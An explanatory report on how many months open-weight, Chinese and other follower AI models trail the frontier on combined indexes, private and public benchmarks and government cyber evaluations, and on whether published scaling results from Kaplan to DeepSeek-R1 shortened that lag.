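# How far followers trail the leading AI models, and whether published scaling results shortened the lag

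## What the lag is, and how a publication could change it

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these by training the model, which means running it on a huge body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Since 2020 the best models have usually come from a few laboratories, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and other developers have reached the same level some months later, a delay this report calls the lag. The lag might shrink when a laboratory publishes what it has learned about making models better, as several did between 2020 and 2025.

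Most leading laboratories keep their models' weights (the trained parameters) private, and people use these closed models through an online service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. Open-weight developers have mostly been followers, but companies with mediocre closed models are followers too. Estimates of the lag often compare groups, such as open and closed models or Chinese and American ones, and an estimate for one pair may not hold for another.

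A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and guessing at random would score 25% on average. The frontier is the best score that any released model has reached by a given date, and a follower is any developer whose best model scores below it.

Progress requires training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP,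 the figure Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*.

### Months and points

Suppose the frontier score on some test is 50 in January, 60 in May and 70 in September, when a follower's new model scores 60. The score gap in September is 10 points. The backward-looking lag, the time since the frontier reached the follower's current score, is four months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach 70. If it does so the following March, that lag is six months, but in September it could only be forecast.

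Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. If the frontier had reached 60 a year before the follower did, the same 10-point gap would have meant a twelve-month lag. Scores also rise in jumps, as developers release new models. If the follower scores 63, no frontier model has matched that score exactly. One can count back to the 60-point model of May, which gives four months and overstates the lag, or to the 70-point model of September, which gives zero and understates it. One can also fit trend lines to both series and measure the distance between them in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) set out these choices and found that Chinese models had a backward-looking lag of five to six months and a forward-looking lag of roughly nine to eleven.

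The direction in which the lag is measured matters when judging a publication's effect. A follower that releases a model three weeks after reading a paper did nearly all the training beforehand, so the backward-looking lag on that day does not reflect the paper's effect. Any effect has to appear later, in how fast followers reach the level the frontier had when the paper came out.

### What the publications revealed and withheld

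A scaling disclosure is a publication that reveals how performance grows with compute, data or reasoning time, or how to obtain that growth. This report tests the hypothesis that followers learn from such publications what works, avoid failed experiments and so catch up sooner. The saving could be large. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to learn how big a model should be for a given budget, and their readers got the answer without repeating those runs. They also point out that a developer can typically afford to train a very large model only once.

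A developer can give away three kinds of information: that something works, how well it scales, and how to do it. The first removes a reader's doubt about whether to pay for an attempt. The second helps the reader decide how much to spend and what to expect for the money. The third, if it is detailed enough to include the settings, saves trial and error. The six documents used as test cases here contain these kinds of information in very different proportions.

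Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied how well models scale by training models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measuring their loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When compute was used efficiently, the loss followed a power law, falling in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, and recommended putting most of it into bigger models and little into more data. It was still unclear whether a lower loss would bring useful new skills.

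GPT-3 settled that question four months later. Brown and colleagues showed that a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type could pick up tasks such as translation and three-digit arithmetic from a few examples in its input, with no further training. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up. The GPT-3 paper also contains much of the recipe: the number and width of the layers, the batch sizes and learning rates, and the share of each data source. But it describes two collections of books, which supplied 8% of the training examples each, only as "internet-based books corpora". It identifies the hardware as V100 chips in part of a Microsoft cluster without giving their number, and OpenAI did not release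 the weights.

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, corrected the advice on budgets. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. The DeepMind team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced the difference partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments to the weights, which developers lower in the course of a run. The earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length, so that losses read off midway looked worse than a properly scheduled short run would have produced. The DeepMind paper gives the fitted formula for the loss,

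L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and E the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and for finite data.

As a test, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. DeepMind said it would not make Chinchilla publicly available, so the model never counted towards the frontier of released models. Outsiders also lacked some of the measurements. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, relied on a partial reconstruction of the data and disputes the original confidence intervals.

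Readers took a rule of thumb from the paper of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at one or two tokens per parameter, and adds that the rule minimises only the loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run will train it on far more data than the rule recommends. Recent open-weight models have used 20 times more data per parameter than recommended, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

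OpenAI disclosed much less than before when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The report does show that the model worked, scoring 86.4% on MMLU against 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It also shows that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve of the form L = aCᵇ + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But the charts express compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader learns that such forecasts can work but not how much compute to aim for.

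OpenAI disclosed a second way to use compute when it announced o1 in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI had improved that reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens a model's successful attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, rising with compute used in training and with compute used for thinking. On the 2024 problems, o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The announcement doesn't describe the rewards or training questions, or give the model size or FLOP count. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, and named "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

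The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published the missing kind of content in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program scores them by a simple rule, either comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against test cases. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This comparison within the group replaces a second large model that older methods needed to judge progress. R1-Zero, a first version trained purely this way,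 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME.

Those last scores and some of the exact settings come from a later, longer revision of the paper, so followers may not have had all of them in January 2025. DeepSeek did release the weights at once, which gave followers more than knowledge. Anyone who downloaded them had a model of that level the same day, whether or not they could have trained one. Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025) reported that the training data and parts of the process stayed private. Within about a week, the company Hugging Face had started *Open-R1*, a project to rebuild the training pipeline and the synthetic data.

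| Date | Publication | Main content | What it revealed | What it withheld or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scaling laws, by Kaplan and colleagues | How well it scales | Power laws for loss; a rule for dividing a budget, later corrected | Any model above 1.5 billion parameters; which skills a lower loss brings |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, by Brown and colleagues | That it works, and much of how | Few-shot abilities; architecture, settings, data mixture, total FLOP | Weights; the contents of two book collections; number of chips |
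| March 2022 | Chinchilla, by Hoffmann and colleagues | How well it scales, and how to divide a budget | Equal growth of model and data; fitted formula; training settings | Weights; the full measurements behind the fits |
| March 2023 | *GPT-4 Technical Report* | That it works | Exam and benchmark scores; success of forecasts from small runs | Size, hardware, compute, data, method, weights |
| September 2024 | o1 announcement, by OpenAI | That it works, and roughly how it scales | Gains from reinforcement learning and from longer thinking | Rewards, training questions, size, FLOP, raw chains of thought, weights |
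| January 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | How to do it | Algorithm, reward rules, training stages, weights | Training data; parts of the pipeline |

### Why the lag might not respond

Followers may lack chips rather than knowledge. A reader of the GPT-3 paper in 2020 knew most of the settings and the total training compute, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, but could do little with this information without a large enough cluster. The DeepSeek team lists sufficient compute among its method's requirements, along with hard questions and a reliable way to check answers. By the revised paper's figures, training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or over five million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. Followers may also lack specialists, whom a paper can't supply. One participant in the GPT-3 workshop compared such models to particle accelerator experiments, which need many specialists working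 together.

Followers might also have found the results on their own. Joel Hestness and colleagues had published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* in 2017. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites it alongside the later scaling work, and Brown and colleagues list it among four studies that had seen smooth power laws. But the mistaken budget rule lasted two years, which is evidence against independent discovery. Hoffmann and colleagues list four models of 175 to 530 billion parameters, including GPT-3 and Gopher, that were all trained on about 300 billion tokens. Several rich laboratories had every incentive to find the better rule, and none published it before March 2022. This evidence is ambiguous, though, because a publication had led them towards oversized models in the first place.

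Leaders may learn as much from publications as followers do. DeepMind built on OpenAI's scaling laws, and a year later OpenAI cited the Chinchilla paper in the passage on predicting loss in its GPT-4 report. If a paper saves both sides the same number of months, models improve sooner but the lag stays the same. Followers may also learn some things without papers. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading because followers can see the general direction from the frontier. Anyone who used o1, for example, could see that long reasoning helped without reading about its training.

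These accounts lead to different predictions. If recipes matter most, followers should gain more from the GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 papers than from the GPT-4 report. If chips matter most, the lag should change with followers' access to compute, whatever anyone publishes. If followers would have made the same progress without the publication, some of them should have begun the same work before it appeared. If leaders benefit equally, scores should rise faster for both groups, with no change in the lag. A shorter lag after a publication is therefore weak evidence on its own that the publication shortened it. Answering the question would require knowing the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened after a publication and what would have happened without it, but only what happened is on record.

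## The lag on combined capability scores

No single benchmark can track the lag for several years. Soon after most benchmarks are introduced, the best models get nearly everything right, and the scores no longer separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The company Artificial Analysis has similar indexes, and most estimates of the lag over several years use one of these scales.

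### How many benchmarks become one scale

The formula comes from item response theory, which researchers in education developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So ARC-AGI is better at separating similar models, but only within a narrow range. About 13 points take a model from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with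 about 35 on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and no assumptions about release dates or training compute. The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as results from other models link their tests. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

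Some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards. A bigger problem for measuring the lag is that each new result changes the whole fit, so old scores move. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, had an ECI of 134.8 in Epoch AI's data of October 2025 and 140.6 in the data of 1 September 2026. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this revision equals about five months of progress. Part of the revision may be due to a change in how models are scored, since the older data often scored a model separately at each reasoning setting and the newer data use a single score. Whatever the cause, a lag calculated from two versions of the data is unreliable.

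### From scores to months

Epoch AI's estimate of October 2025 covers the period since January 2023. Epoch compared the best score of any model with the best open-weight score over time, and measured how many months separated them at each ECI level. The average lag was 3.5 months (3 in the headline), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Since the scores are noisy, Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, and Epoch treated it as having caught up after about 14 months. At times there was no gap, as when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

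In May 2026 Epoch AI used a different method, averaging the daily lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

Epoch used bootstrap resampling to decide what counts as significantly better. It drew many random samples from the full set of benchmark scores, with some scores appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and refitted the index to each sample. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

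Open-weight models trailed closed frontier models by an average of four months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. If every five points doubles the length of the tasks a model can handle, the frontier model could handle tasks about three times as long. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's point estimate has to exceed the closed model's. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

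The 5% rule favors followers, especially those with very uncertain scores, because it only requires that a tie be plausible. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model, has an ECI of 143.8 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Going by the central estimate, it was almost six months behind when it came out in September 2025. But the top of the interval is far above the 150 points of GPT-5, then the frontier model, so under the 5% rule Qwen3-Max would have had no lag. Epoch's estimate excludes Qwen3-Max because it covers only open-weight followers, but an open-weight model with equally uncertain scores would benefit in the same way.

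The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. Four months is well inside the interval of the earlier estimate, and the methods differ in ways that push the result in opposite directions. In October 2025 Epoch counted from the day the frontier first reached a level, and in May 2026 from the last day it was still at that level. This makes a large difference when the frontier stands still. DeepSeek-V2 appeared 14 months after GPT-4, but only ten weeks after Claude 3 Opus, the first model to score higher than GPT-4 in the September 2026 data. On the other hand, the October method could not include levels that no open-weight model had reached yet, such as GPT-5's, so it ignored the unfinished waits that the daily average includes.

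### One model under several rules

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data it has an ECI of 151.0, which puts it between GPT-5, at 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.1. The only other frontier model between those two is GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.3 and came out in October 2025. Someone who overlooked GPT-5 Pro and counted from the release of GPT-5 would get a lag of 8.4 months. With GPT-5 Pro included, the lag still depends on the rule:

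| Rule | Model that sets the date | Lag of Kimi K2.6 at release |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the release of the last frontier model it beats | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Count from the first closed model that equals or beats it | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Count from the first closed model that is significantly better (the 5% rule) | Probably GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | About 4.3 months |

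The last row assumes that Kimi K2.6 had statistically caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals imply that Kimi K2.6 would score higher in about 9% of samples, which is enough to count as caught up. It would beat GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1, in less than 1%. Epoch AI's percentages could differ because it compares both models within the same sample, where their errors may be correlated. In Epoch's May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, with intervals roughly three times as wide.

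The score gap can change much faster than the lag. When Kimi K2.6 was released, it was 7.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points, while the lag grew by only three days.

A daily average also includes the time that passes between followers' releases. Kimi K2.5, the previous version, was 5.7 months behind when it came out in January 2026. No open-weight model had beaten it by the end of March, so the lag had grown to 7.8 months. Applying the strict rule to every day of Epoch's window with the September scores gives an average lag of about seven months, close to the six that Epoch found with the older scores. Estimates made on release days will usually be lower than a daily average, even for the same models.

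### Chinese models and cyber capabilities

Epoch AI has also compared American and Chinese models, using data from 2023 to December 2025. Every frontier model in that period was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Here Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other. The longest lag was again behind GPT-4, which a Chinese model first matched in May 2024. By December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

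Epoch notes that this gap closely resembles the one between open-weight and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But seven months is twice the 3.5 months it had found for open-weight models over almost the same period. The method probably explains much of the difference, since a one-point margin is stricter than a significance test for most pairs of models, and Epoch again averaged over days. The Chinese group also excludes Llama 3.1-405B, which had briefly closed the gap for open-weight models. scaling01 found a slightly shorter backward-looking lag for Chinese models, of five to six months.

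Epoch AI put the lag in hacking and other security skills at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. This estimate uses a separate Cyber ECI, which includes many security benchmarks that the general index does not. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier got a similar result from its own evaluations. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag shrank on its tests.

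### Lags on Artificial Analysis scores

Artificial Analysis publishes two combined scores, and the choice between them affects the measured lag. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The evaluations change between versions, which keeps the index useful for comparing new models. The Progress Index is meant for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, as the ECI does, to put models released years apart on the same scale.

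The most recent estimate of the lag uses the Progress Index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day each major open-weight model's weights became public to the first closed model with an equal or higher score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date, but the lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

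Among the other models in Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These lags show no clear trend, and they cover selected flagship models, so they are not an average over time.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by yaroslavvb, shows a much clearer decline, using version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index and data from 17 June 2026. It covers the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every open-weight model before them. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. If this decline is real, the reasoning-model publications of September 2024 and January 2025 might help explain it, since *DeepSeek-R1* came out less than a month after the peak.

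But the decline disappears on the ECI. The table applies the same rule, counting from the first closed model with an equal or higher score, to Epoch AI's September 2026 data:

| Open-weight model | Release | Lag on the ECI, months | Lag on an Artificial Analysis index, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 1.1 | 2.3 (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 9.8 (yaroslavvb) |
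| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 4.3 (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8.5 | 2.2 (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 | 3.4 (yaroslavvb) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 3.1 (Raschka) |

*How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, redraws the chart with ECI scores and finds that open-weight models were closer to the frontier around the turn of 2025 than in 2026. It also finds that the redrawn chart differs from the Artificial Analysis version.

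The peak at DeepSeek-V3 is probably an artefact. On the Intelligence Index, the first closed model to match it was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, but on the ECI DeepSeek-V3 scores 6.6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index consists of tests that were hard in 2026. Older models got low scores on all of them, so the index barely distinguishes those models, and yaroslavvb warns that the ordering is noisy at the low end of the scale.

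The short lags of 2026 are also doubtful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own evaluations and found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That lag is much closer to the 6.9 months on the ECI than to the 3.4 months on the Intelligence Index.

The ECI isn't enough to conclude that the lag has grown, though. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7, about halfway between o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). Its lag is 1.1 months measured from o1 and 4.3 months measured from o1-mini, which is also Raschka's figure. The table has only six releases, too few to average out such differences.

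Opinions also differed about Kimi K3. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says the model cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Another newsletter writer, thezvi, points out in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. These views are compatible, because a new flagship can bring followers unusually close to the frontier without changing their average pace. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3 is 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, which led at the time.

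### Closed followers

Some American companies with closed models are just as far behind as the open-weight developers. In Epoch AI's data, Elon Musk's company xAI was about three months behind when it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and again with Grok 4.20 in February 2026. Its lag then grew to 6.9 months with Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and was 6.2 months with Grok 4.6 in August. Meta, whose Llama models had led the open-weight field in 2024, switched to a closed model with Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark was 4.6 months behind at release, and two updates that summer were 6.9 and 6.0 months behind. All these lags are counted from the release of the first frontier model with an equal or higher score.

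Even the leading laboratories fall behind at times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about two months behind OpenAI when it came out in February 2026, four months before Anthropic took the lead with Claude Fable 5. Google led in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, but its best model in the September 2026 data, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came out in August with a lag of 5.3 months. It scored 157.1, almost the same as Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was released four weeks earlier and scored 157.3.

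## The lag on separate benchmarks, public and private

An index that averages over many tests cannot show whether followers are equally far behind on all of them. By mid-2026 open-weight models were a month or two behind on one coding index, but eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept unpublished so that developers cannot easily train on them.

### A clock for every score

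Ihle (2026) measured the lag separately on 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. On each benchmark, Ihle set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and it passed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, so Ihle recorded a lag of 4.3 months for each of those.

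The threshold method tends to give longer lags than a count based only on the highest level a model reached, because an open-weight model often passes several thresholds at once. Suppose closed models first pass 50% in January and 55% in June, and an open-weight model jumps from 48% to 57% in October. The method records waits of nine months and four months, although the model has matched a level that closed models first reached only four months earlier. Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month data point in this way on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract puzzles, but on the ECI it was 5.7 months behind at release.

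Ihle dates each wait by the day it ended. Dating waits by the day they began would make the lag seem to shrink in recent figures, because of the waits that began recently, only the short ones have ended. Using the end date makes the lag backward-looking, and a threshold doesn't count until an open-weight model passes it.

Few benchmarks have results for every important model. Ihle dropped a data point if an untested model would probably have passed the threshold first and changed the wait significantly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements. Ihle overruled some of them, always to keep a data point it had rejected. About 110 data points remained.

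At the end of May 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both kinds it had been shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and had grown since. Ihle takes the agreement between the two sets of benchmarks as a sign that the trend is real. The sets are less independent than they look, though, because the same few model releases determine when followers catch up on both. An open-weight model that arrives unusually soon after a closed one shortens the measured lag on both sets.

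The score gap was wide at about the time the lag was shortest, because reasoning models had raised the top scores so quickly that a large gap in points amounted to only a few months. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that o1 led Phi-4, the best downloadable model it had tested, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

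Ihle lists several weaknesses in the data. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 come from the developers. Claude also carried out an audit, which found that a single independent tester had run every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks. On four others, all public, most scores came from developers or outside submissions.

Luck also affects the measured lag, because the first model to pass a threshold has often scored above its true level by chance. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to pass early by luck, which lengthens the measured lag. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty setup there can lower the models' scores and also lengthen the lag. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a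 private mathematics benchmark, and some closed models may have been exposed to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag on private tests look longer than it was.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train them to do well on the public tests. Ihle suspects they do some of this, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Interconnects presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear close behind the best closed models, though it also considers their models genuinely strong.

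CAISI (2026) provided more direct evidence by comparing two sets of benchmarks for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek chose and reported, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. Poor hosting is also unlikely to explain the difference, because CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond.

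| Benchmark | Task | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
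| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two tests with hidden questions, and was close to it or slightly ahead on most of the public ones. But it was also 14 points behind on the hacking challenges, which are public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics and graduate-level science tests are so easy for current models that all three score at least 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. Privacy is therefore only part of the explanation. When Ihle sorted benchmarks by subject, reasoning tests had the longest lag, but all three of them were private, so the longer lag could be due to the subject, the secrecy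 or both.

The October 2026 change to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index raises the same problem. In version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) based 60% of the index on tests with private questions or held-out answers. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, grew from 3 points to 12. Part of that growth comes from harder tests, which spread all the scores further apart. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest reasoning settings also grew, from 20 points to 29, and the same gap for GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. If the whole scale had stretched by similar factors, a 3-point gap would have grown to about 4 to 6 points.

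The remaining growth need not be due to secrecy either. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders most on HLE-Diamond (37% against 68%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%). The first is a refined set of expert questions, and the second consists of research tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Artificial Analysis doesn't describe either as private, but both were new to the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which had been in the index before. A new test may favour the leaders whether or not its questions are secret, because followers have had no time to prepare for it.

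### Government tests

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from a simpler version of the statistical model behind the ECI. This version estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark and has no slopes. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and converted the capabilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. The eight-month lag is close to the 8.5 months that the ECI gives for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and far from the 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index of June 2026.

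Two months later, CAISI found a shorter lag of six months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But the model did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the private coding tasks in PortBench. It scored 42% to DeepSeek's 44% in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a difference well within the margin of error. Z.ai had rated its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 did better on hacking tasks, where CAISI rated it level with Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

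Britain's AISI found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks, each testing a specific skill. AISI's full range is four to seven months, and the upper end comes from longer tasks. In one, a model must break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the security frontier even when new. AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has only a few. A model may also stall on them because it plans badly over many steps, even if it has the hacking skills.

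These figures compare open-weight models with closed ones released no later than February 2026. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its records, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether followers will match them. In July, the British and American institutes jointly ran the first test of a stronger follower, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

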